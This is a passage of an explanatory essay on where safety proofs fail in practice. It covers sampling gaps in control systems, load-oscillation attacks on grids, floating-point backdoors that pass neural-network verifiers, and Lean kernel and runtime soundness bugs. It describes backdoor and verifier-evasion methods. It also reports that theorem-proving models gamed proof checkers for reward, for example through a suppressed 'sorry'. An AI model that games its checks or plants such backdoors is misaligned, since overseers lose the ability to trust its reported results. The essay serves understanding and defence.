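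A relaxed version of the filter succeeded at all four angles. The strict filter required the safety value at the next sample to stay above a positive floor. The relaxed filter could lower that floor as far as zero, which made it less cautious but preserved the safety guarantee.

The proof relies on a true upper limit on the second derivative. Liu and colleagues estimated this limit from five points within each interval and provided a correction for what might happen between the points. The correction depends on another constant that also has to be estimated, and an error in that estimate could leave the margin too small.

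### Do small violations matter?

Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022), in *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, question whether the margin is worth using. The constants it needs are hard to estimate, and overestimating them makes a system very cautious. They argue that if samples are frequent enough, a violation between samples may have no consequences and may even be too small to detect.

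They propose a weaker standard, *practical safety*. For any tolerance $R$, however small, there must be a sampling period short enough to keep the state within $R$ of the safe set at every sample. The definition does not constrain the state between samples. In their simulations of single and double pendulums, the worst departure from the safe set shrank once the sampling period was short enough.

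A simple calculation supports their argument for ordinary motion. Suppose a mass is on the safe side of a boundary at two successive samples, $T$ seconds apart, and its acceleration never exceeds $A$. In between, it can cross the boundary by at most

$$\frac{AT^2}{8}$$

With $A$ = 8 m/s² and 100 samples a second, this is 0.1 mm, which is too small to matter for most machines. With one sample every three seconds, it is 9 m.

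The calculation assumes that the samples show everything relevant to safety. In the X-38 simulation, part of the error did not show up even at the samples and could build up over many of them, so the limit for a single interval gives no protection. A tiny movement can also matter if the machine amplifies it. Taylor and colleagues warn that very fast sampling may excite physical behaviour that the model leaves out. One example is vibration in a robot arm that the model treats as rigid.

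### Resonance

If someone pulls a weight on a spring and lets go, it swings at its natural frequency. If they then push it in time with its swings, each push adds energy before friction has removed the energy from the last one. The swings grow, an effect called *resonance*, until friction removes as much energy in each cycle as the pushes add.

How large they become depends on the *damping ratio* $\zeta$. At $\zeta = 0$ a free swing never dies away, and at $\zeta = 1$ the weight returns to rest without overshooting. If a smooth periodic push has $r$ times the natural frequency, it produces

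$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1-r^2)^2 + (2\zeta r)^2}}$$

times the displacement of a steady push of the same strength.

With a damping ratio of 0.05, each free swing is about 27% smaller than the one before. If a steady push of 1 newton moves the weight by 1 cm, a periodic push that peaks at 1 newton moves it by 1.3 cm at half the natural frequency, 10 cm at the natural frequency and 0.3 cm at twice the natural frequency. At the natural frequency, the swings reach nearly nine-tenths of their full size after seven cycles.

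So limiting each push to 1 newton doesn't by itself limit the displacement to 1 cm, or to any other value. A checker that tests each command separately, using the displacement that a steady push would cause, will approve every push in the series because its model leaves out vibration.

A proof can account for vibration if its model includes the damping. For this weight, the worst pattern switches the push from one extreme to the other at each half-swing and produces 12.7 times the steady displacement. But engineers have to measure the damping ratio, and if the true value is 0.025 instead of 0.05, the worst case roughly doubles. The damping can also change after they measure it, as a bit-flip threshold can.

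### Switching electrical loads in rhythm

Power grids have natural frequencies too. Groups of generators in different regions can swing against each other, typically at 0.1 to 0.8 Hz. Customers may switch appliances on and off whenever they like, so someone who controls enough appliances can drive the grid at one of these frequencies without any single action looking wrong.

Alanazi, Kim and Cotilla-Sanchez (2021), in *Load Oscillating Attacks of Smart Grids*, simulated this on two standard test grids. They assumed that an attacker had taken over smart meters in one region and could disconnect and reconnect part of the load there. On the smaller grid, with 8,550 MW of demand, the attacker switched about 8% of it for a minute. The result depended on the rhythm:

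| Switching frequency | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.4 Hz throughout | A line between regions disconnected, but no customers lost power |
| 0.4 Hz for ten seconds, then 0.025 Hz | The grid split in two, and both parts recovered |
| 0.4 Hz for ten seconds, then 0.1 Hz | The grid split in two, one part collapsed, and 33% of the load was lost |

Across all their tests, this grid was most sensitive between 0.4 and 0.5 Hz. A model of the Polish grid, with 24,558 MW of demand, was most sensitive between 0.45 and 0.75 Hz. Resonance only partly explains the damage. The switching also overloaded lines between regions, and the damage spread when those lines disconnected.

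Alanazi and colleagues also used a simple optimisation to decide how much load to switch at each place. With this allocation, oscillating 3% of the load was enough to cause a blackout on the Polish model at full demand. An earlier method that targeted the same region needed 9%, and one that spread the switching over the whole grid needed 25%. Emergency controls that adjusted generators and shed some load saved the smaller grid from a 25-second attack, but not from one lasting a minute. These results come from simulations, and some of the runs on the Polish model failed to reach a solution.

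A load that responds to the state of the grid can be more dangerous than one that follows a fixed rhythm. Write the grid's state as $x$ and the change in load as $d$, so that

$$\dot x = Ax + Bd$$

A fixed pattern of $d$ pushes the system but leaves $A$ alone, and $A$ determines whether disturbances die away. If the load instead follows the grid's frequency, so that $d = -Kx$, then

$$\dot x = (A - BK)x$$

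and a bad choice of $K$ can make a stable grid unstable. It is like pushing the weight on the spring harder the faster it moves. If the push more than cancels the friction, even a tiny swing grows.

*Exploring the Effects of Load Altering Attacks on Load Frequency Control* (Forystek, Syrmakesis and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction and also shows how much a model's assumptions matter. It simulates a 10% load increase in one area of a test grid, using two models. In the simple model, which has unlimited reserve power, the frequency dips and returns to normal. In the more detailed model, which limits the reserves, the grid stays stable but its frequency cannot fully return to normal. A proof of full recovery based on the simple model would therefore not hold in the detailed one.

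### Data centres that push the grid

Large computing loads already cause oscillations on real grids, even without an attacker. According to a presentation by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026), when thousands of processors train an AI model together, they alternate between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. The processors switch at the same time, so the whole site's demand rises and falls at a regular rate. Training software is designed for speed, and these swings in demand are a side effect.

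*Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026), a report from the same laboratory for the US Department of Energy, puts these oscillations at 0.1 to 2 Hz and 5 to 59 Hz, with some in between. The slow ones could amplify natural swings between regions of the grid. The fast ones could match the frequency at which a nearby generator's shaft twists and wear the shaft out. These oscillations can last as long as the training does, whereas most oscillations on a grid fade or depend on unusual conditions.

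*Understanding the Inception of 14.7 Hz Oscillations Emerging from a Data Center* (Mishra et al., 2025) describes an oscillation on the network of Dominion Energy, a utility that serves many data centres. It lasted two hours and faded by itself, and the operators had not known how to respond. The cause of an oscillation can also be hard to identify. Vanfretti (2026) analysed power swings at a substation supplying a Dominion data centre. They looked like grid instability because someone had noticed them just after a line went out of service, but data from a longer period showed that the load itself was rising and falling.

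The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, issued its highest level of alert about computing loads on 4 May 2026. The *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that NERC had observed large, sudden drops in demand and significant oscillations, both within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to react.

The sudden drops instead occur when data centres detect a fault on the grid and switch to backup power, which many may do at once. Henry reports in *Large Load Risk* that about 3,000 MW of load in Northern Virginia left the grid this way on 22 July 2026, after a fault on a single transmission line.

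Much of NERC's alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), is about gaps in models. NERC says that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these loads. It asks them to take several actions, none of them compulsory. Companies should find out what each site will do, such as AI training or cryptocurrency mining, how fast its demand can change and when its protection systems will disconnect it. They should also review their studies if a site changes its use, and install instruments that record what happens during a disturbance.

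The standard instruments on power grids are phasor measurement units, which summarise the voltage and current many times a second. Chatterjee and colleagues found that these units work well for slow oscillations. But the units' filters are designed to remove signals far from the grid's main frequency, so a fast oscillation appears smaller than it is, even if the unit reports more often. Some utilities are now proposing limits on how much a data centre's demand may oscillate. A site could exceed such a limit while these units showed it complying, so Chatterjee and colleagues recommend adding sensors that record the full electrical waveform.

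## Verified neural networks and floating-point arithmetic

Proofs about neural networks often leave out the rounding in the computer's arithmetic. This is a more basic omission than leaving out what happens between samples, as a safety proof for a control loop may do.

A network that recognises images turns pixel values into one score for each class, such as "3" or "8", and answers with the highest-scoring class. Changes too small for a person to notice can alter the answer. A *robustness verifier* tries to prove that this cannot happen near a given image. For a network $N$, an image $x$ and a distance $\varepsilon$, the claim is

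$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \text{class}(N(x')) = \text{class}(N(x)) \quad \text{for all } x'$$

The distance may be the largest change to any pixel or the Euclidean distance. The *margin* is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class. The claim holds if the margin stays positive for every image within $\varepsilon$ of the original.

A *complete* verifier either proves the claim or produces a counterexample. An incomplete one calculates bounds on the scores, which is faster but sometimes can't determine whether the claim is true. Either kind is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim. Most verifiers, however, analyze the network as if it calculated with real numbers.

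### Sums that depend on their order

Computers approximate real numbers with *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The usual 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits. Near $10^8$, the numbers it can store are 8 apart, so the computer rounds $10^8 + 1$ back to $10^8$. As a result,

$$(10^8 + 1) - 10^8 = 0 \quad\text{but}\quad (10^8 - 10^8) + 1 = 1$$

A single neuron may add thousands of products, in an order that depends on the hardware and the software library. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a matrix calculation squares 10,000 entries of 0.01 and adds the results. The exact total is 1, but an Nvidia A100 graphics processor returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905.

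Rounding can also break simple mathematical facts. In exact arithmetic, the function $x/(|x|+1)$, which some networks use, never decreases as $x$ grows. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) points out that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at $x = 15$ to 0.93749994 at a slightly larger $x$.

Getting the same result repeatedly on one machine is weak evidence that another machine will produce it. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (2026) describes code that reproduced a published file of training labels almost perfectly on one generation of Intel processors. On a newer generation, repeated runs agreed with each other bit for bit, but none of 4,992 entries fully matched the file.

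In 2023, Schlögl and colleagues found across 75 computing platforms that floating-point differences rarely change a network's answer on ordinary images. However, an optimizer can search specifically for images where they do.

### Searching at the edge of a verified claim

Jia and Rinard (2020) carried out the first systematic search of this kind in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They trained two small networks, one on handwritten digits from MNIST and one on small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Their main target was MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the robustness claim into an optimisation problem for a commercial solver. The claims covered changes of up to 0.1 per pixel for the digits and 2/255 for the photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

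The search starts with an image that the verifier certifies as robust and darkens it until the verdict is about to change, locating the brightness factor at which it changes to within $10^{-7}$. Somewhere within the permitted distance of this darkened image, the margin is barely above zero. The search then uses the verifier again to find an image almost exactly at that point.

Finally, it makes random changes of up to $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to the pixels of that second image, keeping any that lower the margin on the real implementation. Changes this small hardly affect the margin in exact arithmetic, but they alter the rounding errors, which can push the margin below zero. The network then gives a different answer for an image that the verifier had certified as safe.

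Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from each collection on five PyTorch implementations, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. The search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 with digits and 66 with photographs. It succeeded most often (32 of 64 cases) against Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors. It failed when the verifier ran out of time or the starting margin on the real implementation was too large. It succeeded whenever that margin was below $8.3 \times 10^{-7}$.

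An incomplete verifier is harder to exploit this way, because its loose bounds can absorb some rounding error. One such verifier, CROWN, verified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones, so Jia and Rinard built a network to exploit it. In exact arithmetic, one neuron stays off throughout the permitted range, but its threshold is exactly at the limit, so a rounding error can switch it on and change the answer. CROWN verified this network as robust, but the search found counterexamples on all five implementations.

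### Networks that detect where they run

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents networks that pass verification but misclassify almost everything on certain machines.

A neural network verifier can be sound in two senses. It is *theoretically sound* if its bounds always contain the output that the network would produce in exact arithmetic. It is *practically sound* if its bounds always contain every output that the deployed network could produce. Those outputs depend on the precision and order of the machine's calculations, and the order may vary from run to run.

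Even a careful verifier can correctly bound a network's exact output but fail to bound the output a machine computes. Many verifiers use *interval arithmetic*, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound and rounds both outwards at every step, so the exact result always stays inside. Let $\omega = 2^{24}$, from which 32-bit floating-point numbers are 2 apart. A verifier that calculates $(1 + 1) + \omega$ gets exactly $\omega + 2$ without rounding, so its interval contains only that number. A machine that calculates $(\omega + 1) + 1$ loses both ones to rounding and gets $\omega$, which is outside the interval.

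Szász and colleagues used this effect to make *detector neurons*, which add fixed numbers and give different results in different environments. Evaluated from left to right, $\omega + 1 - \omega$ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Another neuron detects the order of addition by adding 512 ones, then $\omega$, then $-\omega$. The result is 512 if the terms are added in that order, but 0 if $\omega$ is added first, because each 1 is then lost to rounding.

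When the detector finds the chosen environment, extra connections shift the network's ten class scores by one place, whatever the image, so nearly every answer is wrong. In a digit-recognition network, this shift cut accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%.

The researchers tested three order detectors in eight environments, which differed in software library (one of two), processor (CPU or GPU) and batch size (one or ten images). They also ran eight verifiers on 100 test images: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono.

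| Detector | Where it went off | Verifiers misled |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | In 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, as designed | All eight |
| Order 1: repeated groups of large numbers that cancel, with a 1 in the middle | 5 of 8 environments | None |
| Order 2: 512 equal fractions adding up to 2, then $\omega$ and $-\omega$ | 1 of 8 | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN |
| Order 3: 512 ones, then $\omega$ and $-\omega$ | None of 8 | All eight |

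The misled verifiers declared 94 to 97 of the 100 images robust, as they did for the network without a backdoor. MIPVerify and MN-BaB detected the Order 1 backdoor because their own arithmetic happened to trigger it. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, this backdoor was active for single images but not for batches of ten.

Order 3 is weaker evidence of practical danger because its backdoor misled every verifier but never activated. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should still detect it, since it is very hard to list every order that a complex system might use. These backdoors are also easy to spot because they use very large weights, though an attacker could spread the weights over several layers.

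### The cost of covering every order

There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers. A verifier could cover them all using only the ways that give the lowest and highest results, but simple rules don't find them. For example, adding $\omega$ and three copies of 1.25 from largest to smallest gives $\omega + 6$, because every step rounds up. Adding from smallest to largest gives $\omega + 4$, so "largest first" does not find the minimum.

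Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the smallest and largest possible results of a floating-point sum is NP-hard in general, which would mean that no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every large sum. They have not proved this, but other researchers have proved it for a similar problem, finding the order of additions with the smallest worst-case error. Szász and colleagues argue from this suspected hardness that practical soundness takes much more computation unless the verifier can make strong assumptions about the machine. However, finding a wider range that is certain to contain every possible result takes much less computation than finding the exact range.

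### Natural errors and amplified ones

The effect of rounding depends greatly on who chose the network's weights. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested this on a formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues. The certifier calculates a constant $L$ such that moving an image by a distance $d$ changes the margin by at most $Ld$. If the margin at $x$ is greater than $L\varepsilon$, the network gives the same answer for every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The certifier does its own calculations exactly, but its guarantee assumes that the network also calculates exactly.

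Rounding can produce false certificates even though $L$ is usually an overestimate, which leaves some slack. Murray searched near decision boundaries and found false certificates for all three ordinary networks tested, but they covered distances of only about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$. At the distances Tobler and colleagues had used, between 0.14 and 0.3, a search through ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificate for any test image.

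Murray then altered the weights to amplify the errors. In the digit network, the new weights added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic, the two steps almost entirely cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic, they made the rounding error about a million times larger, for the same reason that $10^8 + 1 - 10^8$ gives 0 instead of 1.

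The alteration lowered the network's accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. The search refuted 24 of those certificates at the standard distance. After similar changes to networks for clothing and photographs, it refuted 204 and 370 certificates, respectively. These are minimum counts, since the search could have missed other invalid certificates.

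An attacker can also exploit rounding without such conspicuous constants. Möller and colleagues adjusted standard image-recognition networks until a chosen image lay almost on a decision boundary. They then made variants by reordering weights or flipping five bits, and tried 256 at a time until two graphics processors gave different answers, so they didn't need a formula for how the processors round.

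The attack worked in more than 90% of attempts for almost every combination of network and processors, and the altered networks kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. One more training step removed most of the backdoors. The networks had no robustness certificates, and a sound verifier would probably fail to certify the chosen image because it is close to a decision boundary. A certificate for a different image would not prevent the attack.

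### Conservative error bounds

One repair is to allow for the largest possible rounding error. If a computer adds $n$ products $w_i z_i$ in any order, and no number is too large or too small for the format, the error is at most

$$\big((1+u)^n - 1\big)\sum_i |w_i z_i|$$

where $u = 2^{-24}$ for 32-bit numbers. For the detector with 512 ones, this comes to about 1,028. The resulting range around the exact answer of 512 includes 0, so a verifier that used this bound could not rule out the backdoor.

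Murray built a certifier on this principle, with additional checks for numbers outside the normal range. It certifies an image $x$ if, for every competing class,

$$\hat m(x) - L\varepsilon - E_0 - E_\varepsilon > 0$$

Here $\hat m(x)$ is the computed margin at $x$, $E_0$ bounds its error, and $E_\varepsilon$ bounds the error at any image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Both bounds are necessary because $L$ applies only to exact margins, so the proof goes from the computed margin at $x$ to the exact margin at $x$, then to the exact margin at another image, and finally to the computed margin at that image.

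The certifier rejected every false certificate the searches found, and approved nothing on the altered networks at the standard distances. On ordinary networks, it took a few milliseconds per image. The table gives the percentage of test images it certified. The results in the last column come from measuring part of the error with an additional run in 64-bit arithmetic, instead of assuming the worst case.

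| Network | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST clothing | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

Murray checked the certifier's theory with a proof assistant, but the certifier itself is unverified Python. It certified nothing with 16-bit numbers, which many accelerators use. The theory also leaves out operations that the hardware fuses and routines specific to one device. Jia and Rinard warn that a bound for ordinary sums may not hold for Winograd convolution, which reaches the same mathematical result through different steps.

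### Exact models and fixed arithmetic

A verifier could instead model the machine's arithmetic bit by bit. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose program verifiers with this ability on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, the tools gave the right verdict for 11% and the wrong one for 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) models 32-bit floating-point arithmetic exactly in the proof assistant Lean. One stage of training a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds with this model and 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python. The proof doesn't cover fast graphics-processor code, so users have to assume or test that its results agree with the model. A verifier that uses exact real arithmetic can also disagree with the deployed network, unless that network calculates exactly too.

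Operators can also fix the precision and order of every calculation. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound for sums if it follows the same steps as the machine. But *TAO* (2025) notes that existing systems for reproducible calculation reduce speed and require engineering effort. The guarantee also applies only to machines that use the chosen order, so a new processor, library or batch size could invalidate it.

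Using coarser numbers can make the order of summation irrelevant. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting a network's intermediate values to multiples of $s_0$ and its weights to multiples of $s_1$. Every exact sum of products is then a multiple of $s_0 s_1$. If the machine's error is less than half of $s_0 s_1$, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum. The verifier must check this coarser network, since a proof about the original may not apply to it. In *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap*, Kushner, McCleeary and Brain (2026) found that errors from such coarsening were rare but serious and hard to predict.

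Kushner and colleagues consider the known repairs far too inefficient to be practical on small embedded devices. They also propose hardware that calculates the most significant bits three times, because none of these repairs protects a deployed network from bit flips.

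## Bugs in proof checkers and language runtimes

Murray checked the theory behind a neural-network certifier with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. Berger and Naseredini checked their Rowhammer theorems with the proof assistant Lean. But a bug in a proof assistant, or in the code it runs on, can make a false theorem look proved.

### The kernel and the runtime

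Lean users write short commands called tactics, for example to simplify an expression or look for a useful lemma. A large program called the elaborator expands these into a complete proof in a very basic language. A smaller program, the *kernel*, then checks every step. The elaborator can be complicated and even faulty, because the kernel should reject any bad proof it produces. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that a proof verified by Lean is therefore as trustworthy as the kernel.

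A soundness bug in Lean's kernel is serious because it can let the kernel accept a proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Every statement follows from `False`, so someone who exploits the bug can use that proof to prove any other statement.

A Lean proof can also fail to establish its theorem when the kernel has no bugs. It may use `sorry` in place of a missing step, or rely on an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on, including `sorryAx`, which `sorry` introduces, so a careful reader runs it before trusting the result.

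Lean is also a programming language. Its compiler turns a verified program into machine code, which relies on the *runtime*, C and C++ code that allocates memory and reads files. A theorem about the program covers only its definitions in Lean, so the compiler and runtime are part of the trusted computing base. Because the official kernel uses the same runtime, a runtime fault can affect proofs as well as programs.

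### A compression program with a proof

In early 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing data and then decompressing it gives back the original:

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d, \ell)) = d \quad \text{whenever } |d| < 2^{30}$$

Here $d$ is the data, $|d|$ its length in bytes and $\ell$ the compression level. This theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker would send files designed to break the decompressor. The main protection against such files is the Lean language, which rules out most memory errors by design.

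In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kiran Gopinathan (2026) describes an attempt in April to break the verified library with a Claude agent. Gopinathan first removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to the older C library, because the agent might have given up early if it knew the code was verified. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed a target huge numbers of altered inputs and check for crashes. They covered six parts of the library, including the ZIP and gzip readers. The agent also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities.

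After about 19 hours and 105,823,818 runs, the agent had found no memory faults in the verified code. It described lean-zip as one of the most memory-safe programs it had analysed and credited Lean's type system. That seems right. An unproved Lean program would probably have had few memory faults too, so the experiment is better evidence for Lean's memory safety than for the value of the theorem.

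The agent did find two faults outside the proofs. The first was in the runtime function that reserves memory for an array of bytes. For an array of $n$ bytes, it asks for $24 + n$, the extra 24 being for bookkeeping. In ordinary arithmetic, $24 + n$ is always larger than $n$. But the processor's 64-bit numbers start again from zero after $2^{64} - 1$, so if $n$ has that value,

$$(24 + n) \bmod 2^{64} = 23$$

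The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes and copies in as much data as the file supplies, overwriting the memory beyond them. A 156-byte archive with an enormous stated content size could trigger this. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had the fault, so it affected any program that read a file using a length an attacker could choose.

The other fault was in lean-zip's archive header parser, which had no theorems proved about it. The parser used the size stated in the header without checking it, so a tiny file could make the program request more memory than the computer had and crash. The standard unzip program first checks the stated size against the size of the file. As with CompCert, the bugs were outside the proved code.

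### A prover that got past its checker

Gopinathan asked for an attack. In the earliest well-known case of a model getting a bad proof past Lean's checks, nobody had.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a language model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, to write Lean proofs. The paper released with the model in April 2025 included two solutions to problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), a discussion that Andy Jiang started on the Lean community's chat server, Wang Jingting pointed out that both solutions relied on a tactic called `apply?` and proved nothing else of substance.

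This tactic searches the library for a lemma that finishes the current step. If it finds none, it inserts `sorry` so that the user can keep working, and Lean shows a warning. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains that a bug in versions before 4.20.0 could suppress the warning. A theorem affected by the bug never passed the kernel's ordinary check, but a checking system that checked only Lean's messages would count it as proved.

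Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three such proofs, two for Putnam problems and one for miniF2F, a set of school-level competition problems. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports a later audit that ran `#print axioms` on every apparently successful proof. The audit removed four solutions at one search budget and eight at another, but found no such proofs from two rival models, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover.

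People in the chat disagreed about whether training caused this. Jason Rute first described it as an AI agent finding and exploiting a bug in Lean. Patrick Massot objected that the kernel was not at fault and that the main problem was a checking system that didn't confirm the kernel had accepted the proof. Thomas Zhu thought the model had cheated its checker but needed no cunning to do so, because it only had to try `apply?` once and get a reward. Rute was surprised that, if so, the model hadn't used the tactic far more often, since it could have "solved" everything that way. A search of the released miniF2F solutions found only one file containing `apply?`.

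Training pressure is the most likely explanation, because training with a checker that accepts bad proofs rewards those proofs. But a handful of proofs cannot show how strongly training favoured the trick. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude much more firmly that provers trained this way will exploit any loophole that increases their reward. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) offers clearer support, reporting reward hacking of its Lean checks during reinforcement learning. Those checks now also confirm that the finished file contains the requested theorem, because a model could otherwise change the statement and prove something easier.

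### Asking for a proof of False

The better-known cases of 2026 began with a person's request to an AI model. Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search for soundness bugs in Lean and in Rocq, another widely used proof assistant. In July, Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Triggering Hulin's bug required a *metaprogram*, a program inside a Lean file that runs while Lean is processing the file. Metaprograms let mathematicians add their own notation and tactics, but they can also send definitions straight to the kernel, bypassing the elaborator's checks. The Lean release note of 22 July 2026 plays down the bug slightly, because a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel already had more direct ways to make the system accept a bad proof.

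Three days later Ramana Kumar published a more alarming result, an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even and triples it and adds one when it is odd. Kumar had produced the file with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted it.

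The file was a deliberate demonstration, not a model's attempt to deceive Kumar. It used a bug in how Lean's kernel handled certain data types. A Lean programmer defines a type by listing the ways to build its values. A tree, for example, might be a label together with a list of smaller trees. This type is *nested* because it appears inside the list type, and the kernel replaces a nested type with a simpler auxiliary type before checking it. If the contents didn't use one of the type's parameters, the replacement omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked the expression the programmer had supplied for it. An ill-formed expression there could lead to a proof of `False`.

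Nanoda did check that position, but the file got past it because of an unrelated bug, according to the Lean developers' postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. When an expression extracted a field from a structure, nanoda did not confirm that the expression named the right kind of structure. The file put such an expression in the position that Lean's kernel did not check, so each kernel missed the error for a different reason.

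Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug shortly before, and the version that accepted the file was about a week out of date. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both bugs were discovered in the same month because models had become good enough to find them.

Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) quotes the response of Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura: "This is going to keep happening." De Moura added that AIs are very good at exploiting such bugs. Brossard also used the same bug to prove that 0 = 1. Lean listed no axioms for that proof, so the check that exposes a hidden `sorry` would not have caught it.

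De Moura was soon proved right. In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove `False`. Lean's release notes for September 2026 describe this as adversarial testing, which implies that people asked for the exploits. Outsiders can't tell, however, whether a model first came across any of them during training.

In one of the three, the kernel went wrong without ever declaring unequal expressions equal. The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition, and its method sometimes fails to recognise that they are. For example, it might establish $A = B$ and $B = C$ but not $A = C$. The kernel stored its successes in groups, so after the first two checks it had $A$, $B$ and $C$ in one group and would accept $A = C$ as well. That answer is true, but whether the kernel gave it depended on what it had checked before.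 According to Lean's notes on the August repair, a crafted file used this to make the kernel generate a rule for recursion whose type disagreed with what the rule computed, and `False` followed from the mismatch. An OpenAI agent built two exploits from this bug.

Another route was through the runtime, which counts the references to each object in memory so that it can free objects no longer in use. The count had only 32 bits. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a file could create enough references to overflow it, and the kernel might then keep using memory that the runtime had already freed. The lean-zip fault also involved a fixed-size number that the designers expected never to overflow, but this one could corrupt the proof checker itself.

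Lean's runtime also relies on GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large whole numbers. GMP versions before 6.3.0 had bugs that could make Lean's results unsound in rare cases, and Lean's official Linux releases had been using 6.1.2. Lean now requires 6.3.0.

Compiled code can disagree with a function's logical definition too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts part of a string. For a request for one byte at an extremely large position, the logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. A user could prove the first result in the ordinary way and the second with `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the answer. Together, the two results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction a user can prove any statement,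 including Fermat's Last Theorem.

Trail of Bits found the mismatch while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. It is not a kernel bug, and `#print axioms` shows that the proof depends on the compiler. Of the faults in Lean, though, this one is most like the memory that changes without a write or the network that runs in 32-bit arithmetic. The proof uses one description of a function while the machine runs something slightly different, and anyone who finds an input where the two differ can use it to derive a contradiction.

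### Second opinions

Lean's developers recommend a tool called *comparator* for checking proofs from untrusted sources. It runs the submitted file in a sandbox and exports the proof as plain data, which can't run code. It then confirms, in a separate process, that the theorem is the one the user asked about, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. It doesn't allow tactics such as `native_decide`. Comparator stops many attacks, including Hulin's, but it didn't stop the Collatz exploit, because the ill-formed definition remained in the exported data. Lean's developers also advise using an external checker such as nanoda.

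The table shows how nanoda would have coped with the faults in the official system.

| Fault in Lean's kernel or runtime | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|
| Unchecked parameters in nested types | Only an out-of-date version, through a separate bug |
| Equality answers that depended on earlier questions | No |
| Extracting data from something the kernel should treat as a proof | Yes |
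| Overflowing reference count | No |

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) gives the usual argument for cross-checking, that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be in another. This argument is sound for honest mistakes. If a faulty proof passes one kernel with probability $p$ and another with probability $q$, and the kernels' bugs are unrelated, it passes both with probability $pq$, which is far smaller than either.

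An attacker can look for a bug in each kernel separately and then write one proof that exploits both, so the search effort is the sum of the effort for each kernel, not the product. Combining the bugs takes extra work, because they have to fit together as well as they did in Kumar's file. Kernels are also less independent than they look. Lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, shared the Collatz bug because that part of its code was copied from the official kernel. Nanoda is written in a different language but still accepted one of the August proofs, and Lean's notes don't mention a separate bug in it.

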